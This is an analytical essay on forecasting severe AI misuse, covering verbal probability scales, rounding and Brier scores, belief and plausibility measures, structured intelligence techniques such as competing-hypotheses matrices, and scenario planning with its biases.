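Publishing a scale does not ensure that readers use it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people eight statements from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had meant. The answers overlapped with the ranges in Directive 203 by an average of 32% when people saw only the words, and 66% when the range followed in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". A link to the full table, or a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the phrase, made little difference. In an earlier survey by other researchers, people had opened such a table only one time in eight.

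The measure is harsh, because a reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 8–15% is entirely within the official range but scores only 47%. However, Mandel and Irwin (2021) re-analysed the data with a more lenient measure in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* and reached the same conclusion. British readers have particular trouble with "realistic possibility". Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* collected estimates from more than 5,000 people through a quiz and found they disagreed more about this phrase than about any other.

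Words are also hard to calculate with. If an attack needs two independent steps and each is "unlikely" on the American scale, the chance that both succeed could be from 4% to 20%. *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers* reports that people, including intelligence analysts, calculated more accurately with single numbers than with words. Numerical ranges such as "0.70 to 0.80" were no better than words in this respect, so a forecaster who gives a range should also state a central estimate.

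*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* found that forecasters were more overconfident when they gave their estimates in numbers, especially if they were poor forecasters. Putting a number on a guess does not make it more accurate, but it does let others check it later.

### How much accuracy rounding loses

The British guidance favours words because a figure such as 55% may look more precise than the evidence allows. If forecasters can't make such fine distinctions, rounding their numbers shouldn't make the forecasts less accurate. Friedman and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts on 380 questions from a geopolitical forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015. They replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its verbal band and compared the Brier scores. For example, a forecast of 72% is "likely" under Directive 203, so it became 67.5%.

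| Scale used for rounding | Average increase in Brier score, all forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 203 (seven bands) | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Low, moderate and high (three bands) | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Likely or not (two bands) | 31.4% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters, the top 2% in each year of the tournament, lost the most from rounding because their scores were already close to zero. If one of them gives a 2% chance to an event that does not happen, the score is 0.0004. Rounding that forecast to the midpoint of the lowest of three bands raises it to 16.7% and the score to 0.028, about 70 times worse.

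These results are a strong argument against expressing likelihood as "high" or "moderate" confidence, but a much weaker one against Directive 203, whose scale reduces the average forecaster's accuracy by almost nothing. They also count against The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, in which a former US analyst argues that four bands would be more accurate than seven. The analyst also complains, more convincingly, that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they had written or edited used the official scale.

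Stating probabilities in words probably harms forecasts more than the table shows, because the test assumes that readers know exactly which range each phrase stands for. The test also uses the Brier score, which barely changes when one very small probability is replaced by another. Rounding 0.1% up to 3% therefore has almost no effect on the result, even though it multiplies the expected harm by 30.

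The findings apply less clearly to severe misuse. Participants made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, whereas misuse forecasts often look years ahead. The benefit of precision at low probabilities also depended on skill. Rounding forecasts below about 14%, the lowest of seven equal bands, made superforecasters' scores 86% worse on average, but the median effect across all forecasters was a slight improvement. A forecast of 1% rather than 4% is therefore useful only if the forecaster can tell the two apart, which is hard to check when events are rare.

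### Belief and Plausibility

A single probability doesn't show how much of it comes from evidence and how much from guesswork. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes quantifying the difference. He distinguishes randomness, such as not knowing which face of a die will come up, from ignorance, such as not knowing what is on the faces. He accepts that probability works well where randomness dominates, and he considers cyber intrusions common enough for it to be useful, but he argues that ignorance dominates for AI catastrophes.

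Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces. One has a star and two are blank. He gives three different answers to questions about the next roll:

- You can be certain of only one star, so your Belief that a star will come up is 1/6. Belief measures the evidence in favour.
- A star is on one of the three faces you have seen, so a reasonable estimate of the probability is 1/3.
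- Up to four faces could have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. Plausibility is whatever remains after subtracting the evidence against.

Lohn writes this as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that the event will happen, N is certainty that it will not, and I is ignorance. The three add up to one. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N), which leaves out ignorance.

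Very different states of knowledge can therefore produce the same probability. The triplets [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give 0.25, since 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75) and 0.001/(0.001 + 0.003) are equal. An expert with the first triplet has no ignorance and considerable evidence against a catastrophe, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.25. An expert with the second knows almost nothing, so Belief is 0.001 and Plausibility is 0.997.

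Triplets could also show what experts disagree about. In one study, a group of sceptics put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.001, and a more concerned group put it at 0.25. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief, 0.0005, if the sceptics thought they had strong evidence against extinction and the concerned group thought there was hardly any evidence either way. Nobody had asked the groups the questions needed to check this. He recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for probabilities but also ask them separately how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome.

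The method's results can depend heavily on the rule used to combine experts' views. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain that a catastrophe will happen, and assign the remaining 85% and 80% to certainty that it won't. One standard rule gives a combined Plausibility of 4%, while another gives 32%. Lohn acknowledges that this variation is an important shortcoming. He also concedes that experts may be less accurate with these measures than with probabilities, which they have more practice using.

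### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief to be updated with evidence, reply that people still need a single probability to make a decision. Friedman and colleagues argue that to support a high-stakes decision logically, a person must believe success is likely enough for the expected benefits to outweigh the costs. Suppose restricting an AI model would cost $10 million and halve the chance of an attack that does $1 billion of damage. The restriction is worth its cost if the chance of the attack without it is above 2%.

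Ordinary probability can also represent ignorance. For Lohn's die, suppose each hidden face has a 1/3 chance of having a star, matching the share of stars among the faces already seen. The die then has one, two, three or four stars with probabilities of about 30%, 44%, 22% and 4%. The chance of rolling a star lies between 1/6 and 4/6 and averages 1/3, so this one distribution contains all three of Lohn's numbers.

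A forecaster can do the same with the hazard rate of an attack. For one country with 20 years without an attack, the flat prior gives an estimate of 5% a year, with a 90% range of 0.3% to 15%. If the forecaster instead had records from 50 very similar countries, with 50 attacks between them in the same 20 years, the estimate would again be about 5%, but the range would be only 3.9% to 6.2%. If an attack happens in the following year, the estimate based on one country rises to 9.5%, while the estimate based on 50 countries rises only to 5.1%. The width of the range serves as a confidence rating that can be used directly in a calculation.

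Lohn objects that a distribution requires assumptions about its shape that analysts can rarely justify. This criticism is fair when the record is empty, since the choice of prior can change the estimate severalfold. But his own formula for probability also relies on an assumption about ignorance. For the triplet [0.001, 0.099, 0.9], leaving ignorance out gives a probability of 1%, whereas splitting it evenly between the two outcomes gives 45%.

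### Deciding whether to restrict a model

Under the 2% threshold, those two treatments of the same evidence lead to opposite decisions about the model. Lohn is right that reporting only "1%" would hide this from decision-makers, who need to know that the answer depends on an assumption about what is unknown. But Belief and Plausibility don't determine the decision either, as the Bayesians correctly argue, because here they are 0.1% and 90.1%, and the threshold lies between them.

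Neither plausibility nor Belief would work as a rule for restricting models. If regulators restricted every model for which severe misuse was plausible, they would also restrict harmless models that nobody had tested. Lohn expects ignorance to produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers that motivate more aggressive policy action". If regulators instead waited for a high Belief, a developer could avoid restrictions by not looking for evidence of danger.

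The amount of ignorance matters most when the decision can wait or be reversed. If a 25% estimate rests on thorough evidence, another test is unlikely to change it, and the company may as well decide now. If the estimate rests on almost no evidence, a two-month study of how much the model helps novices could change it substantially. In that case, the company could limit access to vetted users until the results arrive.

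## Structured intelligence techniques and whether they improve accuracy

A clearly stated estimate can still be inaccurate. Intelligence agencies try to improve the reasoning behind their estimates with structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures for exposing assumptions and comparing explanations. These techniques were optional for American analysts until two failures, the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons. A 2004 law then made them mandatory, although hardly anyone had tested whether they worked (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018, *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*). The techniques most relevant to a threat that nobody has seen are the key assumptions check, the analysis of competing hypotheses and red teaming.

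### The key assumptions check

A forecast can depend on an unstated assumption. *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, a chapter by the former CIA officer Richards Heuer, warns that an analyst's conclusions may come from assumptions about how to read the evidence rather than from the evidence itself. The key assumptions check is a way to find such assumptions before they cause an error.

*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes a CIA paper that applied the check to a widely shared judgement. The analysts identified four assumptions behind the judgement. For each one, they weighed the evidence for and against it, noted what information was missing, and worked out what would follow if it was wrong. They also looked for signs that the assumption had once been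 correct but no longer was. Finally, they recorded how confident they were in each assumption and how much the judgement depended on it.

Suppose an analyst judges that no terrorist group will carry out an AI-assisted biological attack in the next two years. The analyst may be assuming that groups seeking mass death lack laboratory skills, that a chatbot can't make up for this, and that an AI company would notice them trying. Checking for outdated assumptions is especially useful here, because a correct belief about what chatbots can't do may become false within a year.

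### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Heuer designed the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a favoured explanation and discount the rest. The current version has eight steps:

1. List all the possible hypotheses, which should be mutually exclusive.
2. List the relevant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. Rate how well each piece fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
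4. Remove evidence that does not help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up only the negative ratings. The hypothesis with the total closest to zero is the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical pieces of evidence had a different interpretation.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Identify future observations that would support or undermine them.

Step 5 can favour the hypothesis with less support. Mandel and colleagues give an example in which hypothesis A has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, while hypothesis B has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH ranks B as more likely, although four of the five pieces of evidence strongly support A. Mandel and colleagues suspect that this rule misapplies the philosopher Karl Popper's argument about falsification. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but one piece of conflicting evidence rarely refutes a claim such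 as "Iran is developing a nuclear weapon".

### A matrix for the missing biological attack

The matrix below applies ACH to the question of why nobody has seen an AI-assisted biological attack. The ratings are illustrative.

| Evidence | No capable actor wants to attack | Actors want to, but AI does not help enough | Safeguards stop them | Attempts exist but go undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The record contains no AI-assisted biological attack | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
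| No terrorist group is known to have started a self-sustaining epidemic before capable AI | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Studies comparing chatbots with other tools had no clear-cut result | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attackers can download models that no company monitors | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Sum of negative ratings** | **0** | **0** | **−1** | **0** |

Three hypotheses tie for first place. The first three rows don't affect the result because they contain no negative ratings. The empty record is especially uninformative because the analyst chose all four hypotheses to explain it. It is about equally probable under each, so the likelihood ratio between any two is about 1.

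Only the last row distinguishes between the hypotheses, and its one negative rating is debatable. An analyst who thinks downloadable models are too weak to help with a biological attack would change the −1 to 0, and all four hypotheses would then tie.

The hypotheses are also not mutually exclusive, since several causes can operate at once. The analyst could ask for the main cause instead, but a company also needs to know about the lesser ones. Lack of interest could explain most of the missing attacks, and removing the safeguards would still be dangerous if they were stopping a single capable group.

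The matrix is more useful for showing what evidence to look for. Suppose a trial finds that novices with an AI model complete difficult laboratory work far more often than novices without one. Using invented numbers, say this result had a 10% chance if AI does not help enough and a 60% chance under each of the other three hypotheses. If all four started at 25%, the hypothesis that AI does not help enough would fall to about 5%, and the others would rise to about 32% each. This one trial would shift the probabilities more than the first three rows combined, but it wouldn't show whether the missing attackers are uninterested, blocked or hidden.

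### Red teaming

In red teaming, people play the adversary. AI companies use the term for testers who try to get harmful answers from a model, but an analytic red team tries to work out what an attacker would choose to do. This guards against what Artner and colleagues call mirror imaging, the assumption that foreign leaders would behave much as one's own would.

The organisers give the team an adversary's goals, resources and knowledge, and hold back anything the adversary would not know. The team then chooses a target and a general approach and explains its choices. The analysts compare those choices with their own forecast, and revise it if the team found an option they had missed or rejected one they had assumed the adversary would choose. In an exercise on AI misuse, a team playing a criminal gang might decide that a stolen password is cheaper and more reliable than an AI-written attack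 tool.

A successful red-team exercise shows that an attack is conceivable, but not how likely it is. The organisers give the team the goal of attacking, so the exercise can't show whether anyone else has that goal. Team members may also be more skilled or more patient than real attackers. JASON discussed red-team exercises as a way to generate insight, and found that the related collaborative experiments defence officials were planning had no clear objectives or measures of success.

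In devil's advocacy, one person argues against the prevailing view. The Vatican created the role of devil's advocate in 1587 to challenge candidates for sainthood, according to *Smart savvy insightful analytic tradecraft to enable homeland security*. Artner and colleagues cite academic studies in which the technique did not necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions and sometimes made them more confident in the hypothesis they already preferred.

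### Testing ACH on working analysts

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation to two groups. The analysts had an average of 14 months' experience. One group had half a day of training in ACH and then used it, while the other used no set technique.

They had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. This was enough to calculate the right answer, assuming the characteristics were independent. The man had a 46% chance of belonging to the Conda tribe, 31% for Dengo, 15% for Bango and 8% for Acanda. Mandel and colleagues analysed the probabilities the same 50 people gave, so the two papers are not independent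 evidence.

| Result | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
| Considered how informative the evidence was | 80% | 32% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 64% | 100% |
| Average error in the probabilities (0 is perfect) | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The differences in choosing the right tribe and in average error were not statistically significant. With so few analysts, the first result is compatible with ACH making them anywhere from about 24 percentage points less likely to choose correctly to 29 points more likely. The experiment gives agencies no reason to expect ACH to improve accuracy, though it doesn't prove that ACH is useless.

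Neglecting the population shares is more worrying. These shares are base rates, and ACH has no step for including them. An analyst who combined all 12 characteristics perfectly but ignored the base rates would choose Acanda, narrowly ahead of Conda, even though Acanda is the least likely tribe. Forecasters of severe misuse could make the same mistake if they notice that some evidence fits a terrorist plot and forget how rare such plots are.

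Defenders of ACH can fairly object that many analysts in the ACH group did not follow the method. Only five of the 25 relied solely on inconsistent evidence, as it requires. Most of the others also counted evidence in favour of each hypothesis, which Dhami and colleagues consider a better strategy because it discards less information. The analysts who did not use ACH also showed little sign of the confirmation bias that it is meant to correct.

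Even so, some parts of ACH may help. Analysts who used it were much better at rating how useful each characteristic was. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a statistical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for analysts who didn't use it. But within the ACH group, analysts who rated the characteristics well were no more accurate in their final probabilities.

### Correcting the numbers afterwards

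The analysts' probabilities for the four tribes should have added up to 100%, but on average they totalled 177% with ACH and 154% without it. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each person's answers to the nearest set that totalled 100%. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% became 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This cut the average error across all 50 analysts from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging everyone's adjusted answers reduced it to 0.09, a total improvement of 61%.

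That figure overstates the analysts' collective knowledge. Someone who knew nothing and gave each tribe 25% would have had an error of about 0.135, lower than the average analyst's even after the adjustment. Averaging also reduced the error of randomly generated answers by a similar amount. However, it improved the ranking of the tribes only when the answers came from analysts. Most of the reduction in error came from combining just two or three people's answers, so even a small team forecasting misuse should collect separate estimates and average them.

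### The critique of structured techniques

Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock argued in a 2018 critique that structured techniques can make judgements less consistent, because splitting one judgement into dozens of small ratings creates more opportunities for error, especially when nobody has defined ratings such as "consistent". The UK analysts' results fit this argument, since only one of the 25 who used ACH applied the rating scale consistently. Chang and colleagues also warned that analysts may overcorrect, for example by becoming underconfident after being trained to avoid overconfidence.

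*Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) criticizes agencies for adopting structured techniques because they sounded sensible and respected insiders endorsed them, without testing whether they worked. The paper suggests that some of these techniques could be making analysis worse.

The earlier evidence was mixed. Artner and colleagues found that none of the agencies they studied routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of analysis. They cite a study from 2000 in which structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one experiment but had little effect in another. In a third experiment, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) reduced confirmation bias only among people who had not worked in intelligence.

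Manger and van der Weide, in RIEAS's *Journal of European and American Intelligence Studies* (2025), found that more rigorous forecasts tended to be more accurate. They scored 105 forecasts by trainee analysts in the Dutch armed forces for rigour, using American standards for sourcing, argument and other qualities. Rigour had a correlation of −0.36 with Brier scores, which are lower for more accurate forecasts. But the score for analysing alternatives, the quality that ACH is supposed to improve, had no significant correlation with accuracy. The study also can't show that rigour made the forecasts more accurate, because abler trainees may have been better at both.

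### Transparency and record-keeping

Defenders reply that structured techniques have purposes besides accuracy. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, argues that their main value is to make reasoning clearer and easier to defend, even if they improve accuracy only modestly. They leave a record that others can review and revise as events develop. A company that decides to release an AI model could use such a record to show what it assumed about attackers, and a later reviewer could identify any assumption that proved wrong.

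The RAND review gives this argument some support. Artner and colleagues read 63 intelligence papers and found that the minority using structured techniques generally considered a wider range of outcomes. Many of the others assumed that current trends would continue. But the reviewers judged the papers' quality without checking whether the forecasts came true, and the papers covered different topics.

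A record is useful only if it shows how the analyst reached the conclusion. In the UK experiment, more than a third of the analysts who used ACH reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix, so anyone reviewing those matrices later would have been misled. Gustafson also claims that structured techniques reduce the risk of catastrophic misjudgement, but the experiments provide no evidence for this.

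The best argument for these techniques is that they could help analysts think of hypotheses. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* points out that people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities, and that analysts can't reach the right answer if they never consider it. The experiment didn't test this benefit, because the UK analysts received all four hypotheses in advance. Analysts facing an unseen threat have to come up with their own, and a matrix or a red team could help even if its scores are worthless. It therefore makes sense to use these techniques to generate explanations and record assumptions, and to estimate probabilities separately, using base rates and several people's independent judgements.

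### What 1,514 Canadian forecasts show

Intelligence analysts can forecast well, at least on some questions. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. One forecast was a 1-in-10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. The study did not compare structured techniques with other methods, so it can't show whether the techniques contributed to the results.

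The analysts' forecasts were on the correct side of 50% in 94% of cases. They were also very good at distinguishing events that happened from those that did not. For one of each picked at random, there was about a 94% chance that the analysts had given a higher probability to the one that happened. Their average Brier score was 0.074, whereas always forecasting the overall frequency of events would have scored 0.240. Mandel and Barnes excluded forecasts with ambiguous outcomes, but including them raised the score only to 0.090.

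The analysts were underconfident, particularly on harder and more important questions. Mandel and Barnes found that making the probabilities more extreme, for example by changing 75% to 90%, corrected much of this underconfidence. The adjustment reduced the typical gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, replied that the questions may have been easy. About 96% of the forecasts looked less than a year ahead, and more than half had nearly perfect scores. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* later examined a larger set of Canadian forecasts and found no support for easy topics as the main explanation for the high scores. It again found good calibration and underconfidence.

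Even if the questions were hard, answering them well is little evidence of skill at forecasting a first-of-a-kind attack. The Canadian study included hundreds of events that happened and hundreds that did not, so Mandel and Barnes could measure how well the analysts told them apart. Nobody can do this for a type of attack that has never happened. The analysts could also learn from outcomes within months, while someone forecasting the first AI-assisted biological attack may go decades learning only that it has not happened yet.

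A single missed catastrophe would also barely change the average Brier score. Adding a forecast of zero probability for a catastrophe that then happened would have raised the Canadian forecasts' average by less than 0.001.

Mandel and Barnes advise other agencies not to copy the correction without first studying their own forecasts. The correction changes every 10% forecast to zero, which improved calibration on the Canadian questions. Copying it could be dangerous when forecasting severe misuse, because a 10% forecast of a biological attack would become a forecast that the attack was impossible.

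## Scenario planning and its effect on probability judgements

Structured techniques seem most useful for finding possibilities that analysts would otherwise miss. Scenario planning has the same purpose but deals with whole futures. Planners write several contrasting stories about how the world might develop, then ask what they would need to do in each. They usually avoid ranking the stories by likelihood, but readers tend to judge likelihood anyway, and experiments show that vivid stories distort those judgements.

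### What scenarios are for

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, developed scenario planning in the 1950s to think about nuclear war, which had almost no history to learn from. According to Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020), Kahn said scenarios provide "ersatz experience".

Pierre Wack brought scenario planning to the oil company Shell. In the early 1970s most of its managers expected oil to stay cheap, and Wack's team gave them stories in which producing countries pushed the price up sharply. When prices jumped in late 1973, Shell had already thought about how to respond. Wack meant the stories to make managers notice what they had taken for granted, not to predict what would happen.

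Wack also separated uncertain events from those that were already determined. Heavy monsoon rain in the upper Ganges basin, for example, means a flood downstream within days. Similarly, a developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded, so every AI misuse scenario that takes place after its release has to include people who still have it.

Schwab (2026), in *A (Possible) Two-Prongued Kill Chain*, describes a scenario that combines attacks on a power grid with AI-driven disinformation at a tense political moment. Schwab considers the combination fairly unlikely in any single year and calls the story a stress test. Emergency planners can use it to check whether grid operators and election officials could cope together, even if the exact events never happen.

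### Building scenarios for AI-enabled intrusion

Suppose a group of hospitals wants to prepare for AI-enabled break-ins to its network over the next three years. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. List the driving forces, such as the cost of running AI agents, how fast hospitals fix software flaws and how often victims pay ransoms.
2. Pick the critical uncertainties, which are the forces that matter most and are hardest to predict.
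3. Write a small set of contrasting stories in which those uncertainties turn out differently.
4. Work out what each story would mean for the hospitals.
5. Choose signposts, or indicators, that would show which story is coming true.

For the second step, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) builds its cyber scenarios from three uncertainties: whether anyone intends the outcome, whether few or many people have access to the capability, and whether a human approves the critical action. Because misuse is always deliberate, only the last two remain uncertain, and they combine to give four scenarios.

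| | A person approves each break-in | AI agents act alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Few groups have the tools** | State-backed teams choose a few valuable hospitals | A few gangs attack hundreds of hospitals at once |
| **Many people have the tools** | Petty criminals extort local clinics | Amateurs launch attacks they barely understand |

Offline backups would help in all four scenarios, so the hospitals can buy them without deciding which one is most likely. A round-the-clock security team might be worth its cost only if agents act alone. Falling prices for criminal hacking services would be a sign that many people are getting the tools.

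A hospital that plans with scenarios can avoid ranking them by likelihood only while it can afford to prepare for all of them. Once it has to choose between funding its security team and funding something else, it needs to know how likely each scenario is.

### Why detail makes a story seem likely

Adding a detail to a scenario can't make it more probable. The chance that a gang shuts down a hospital after fooling an employee with a cloned voice can't exceed the chance that a gang shuts down a hospital by any means. Even if each of a scenario's six details is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole scenario has only a 26% chance of being right.

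People often judge two claims together to be more probable than one of them alone, an error called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman named Linda who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. Participants ranked "bank teller and active feminist" as more probable than "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. They ranged from undergraduates with no background in statistics to doctoral students who had taken several advanced courses in probability and decision theory. In all 12 comparisons across these groups, the combined description got the higher average ranking because it better matched participants' picture of Linda.

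A specific event can also be easier to imagine than a general one. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and another group how many seven-letter words with "n" in the sixth position. The median answers were 13.4 and 4.7, although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" in the sixth position.

The most relevant experiment involved 115 professionals who worked in forecasting and planning, many of whom used scenarios. In July 1982, one group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended that year. The first group's average estimate was 0.14%, and the second's was 0.47%. *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that because each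 group saw only one statement, nobody could have taken the statement that mentioned only a suspension to mean a suspension without an invasion.

The two averages contradict each other, but the experiment can't show which is further from the truth. Mentioning Poland may have reminded one group of a realistic cause that the other had overlooked. A scenario about AI misuse can improve a forecast in the same way. Readers whose estimates rise after reading a scenario should therefore ask whether it gave them a new reason to expect an attack or only made a familiar one more vivid.

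The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such errors disappear when people think in frequencies instead of probabilities. *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, by Collins, reviews the dispute. Tversky and Kahneman's paper partly supports him. In a question about heart attacks, the share of people making the error fell from 65% to 25% when they gave a number out of 100 men instead of a percentage. But the question about words in a novel also asked for a count, and people still got it wrong when they saw only one version. A forecaster can ask how many of 1,000 hospitals will suffer an attack, and should also put the general and detailed versions of the question side by side. Asking for a count is harder for the first AI-assisted epidemic, because it has no obvious set of 1,000 cases.

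### Why separate routes add up to too much

Several scenarios together can inflate an estimate further. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained why in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

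where s is the support. Breaking A into named parts usually increases its support, because the parts bring to mind evidence that the general description did not. If "an attack" has a support of 1 and "no attack" has 9, the judged probability is 10%. If listing the routes to an attack doubles its support to 2, the probability rises to 2/11, or 18%, with no new information about the world.

In one experiment, students estimated on average that natural causes account for 58% of deaths. When they judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%. Listing unnatural causes separately raised that total from 32% to 53%, although the true share in the United States was below 10%. Listing the parts brought the first estimate closer to the truth but moved the second further away, so a forecaster can't assume that a longer list will improve an estimate.

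Experts make the same mistake. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave doctors a description of a patient and asked each for the probability of one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, but the average probabilities added up to 164%.

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports a similar effect among political experts. Tetlock asked them to work through scenarios for countries such as Canada and Japan. As they considered more specific stories, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes rose until the total was well above 100%. The effect was greatest among "foxes", Tetlock's name for experts who draw on many ideas. Foxes had been the better forecasters, but they found something believable in too many stories, and the exercise made their forecasts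 less accurate.

Forecasts of misuse are prone to this error because analysts often divide the work by type of attacker. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that an AI-enabled intrusion will shut down the hospital group next year at 10%. Four specialists then each estimate the chance that the first shutdown will happen by one particular route.

| Route to the first shutdown | Judged separately | Scaled to total 10% |
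|---|---|---|
| A gang uses a downloaded model | 7% | 3.9% |
| A gang misuses a model that a company monitors | 4% | 2.2% |
| A state-backed team attacks | 4% | 2.2% |
| An employee with a grudge attacks | 3% | 1.7% |
| **Total** | **18%** | **10%** |

Only one route can come first, so the four probabilities should total no more than 10%. Scaling them down makes them consistent, but it assumes that the forecaster was right and the specialists were wrong, when the forecaster may have forgotten about employees.

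A base rate can help settle the matter. If 6% of similar hospital groups had such a shutdown last year, the specialists need a reason other than a convincing story to expect three times as many. A new tool that criminals are known to be using might be a good reason.

The hospitals could also give one person all four routes plus "no shutdown" and require the answers to total 100%, but this has its own bias. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that people give answers too close to an equal share for each option, which here would be 20%. It is safer to ask first how likely a shutdown is, and then divide that probability among the routes.

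### Attaching questions to scenarios

*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2021; first published 2020) proposes combining scenarios with probability forecasts. Scoblic and Tetlock consider scenarios "too panoramic" to guide decisions and single forecasts too narrow. Planners would still start with contrasting scenarios, but would attach a cluster of short-term questions to each. The answers indicate which scenario is unfolding, and forecasters can get a score for each question within months.

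Planners can check the wording of each question with the "clairvoyance test" described in Treasurers Roundtable's *Strategic Foresight* (2021). A question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will I fall in love?" is too vague, but "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes. The State of AI Report made a similarly specific prediction about an AI-enabled attack so severe that NATO or the United Nations would meet urgently in response. The word "urgently" excludes routine meetings, such as the scheduled debate on AI that the UN Security Council had already held in September 2025. Even a clear question can be a poor measure of an attack's severity, because diplomats may call a meeting for political reasons or fail to call one after a serious attack.

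A question is useful if a particular answer would be much more likely in one scenario than in the others. Suppose the hospitals give a 20% chance to the scenario in which amateurs launch autonomous attacks. They ask whether police will charge somebody acting alone with such an attack by the end of 2027. They judge a charge 60% likely if that scenario is unfolding and 20% likely if it isn't. A yes would then raise the scenario's probability from 20% to 43%, and a no would lower it to 11%. A cluster contains several questions because one answer could easily mislead.

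The planners' 60% and 20% are guesses, and nobody can check them by scoring the question. Events that forecasters can check within six months also often reveal little about the next ten years. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. Clusters of questions are therefore becoming easier to answer, but it is still hard to know how much each answer should change the probability of a scenario.

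Insurers quantify a scenario by estimating the damage it would cause. This estimate is useful for deciding how much protection to buy, but it assumes that the scenario happens. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, wants it to require the same for severe AI risks. *Dark Speculation* (2025) applies the idea to a biological attack in which AI gives a would-be terrorist the skills to make a weapon. The story proceeds in separate steps, which makes it easier to convert into a pathway model that multiplies the probabilities of the steps.

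### The Belfer Center pre-mortem

A pre-mortem, a technique popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, begins by assuming that something has gone wrong and asks why. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper et al., 15 October 2026) applies the technique to terrorism. Casper told Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that the group hopes to help prevent the attack or, if it happens, to speed up an informed discussion so that it doesn't happen again. The paper counts an event as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds taken from definitions in AI laws.

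The pre-mortem traces the imagined attack back to mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments across a model's life. If the attacker used a downloaded model, for example, the pre-mortem examines the website that hosted it, the developer's decision to release it, the tests the developer ran beforehand and the rules that allowed the release. People can still change all of these. The method is a good way to find weak safeguards, but it doesn't estimate how likely the attack is, because it assumes the attack from the start. The two fictional attacks that illustrate the pre-mortem could also make the danger seem more likely than the evidence justifies. The 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* used invented cases too.

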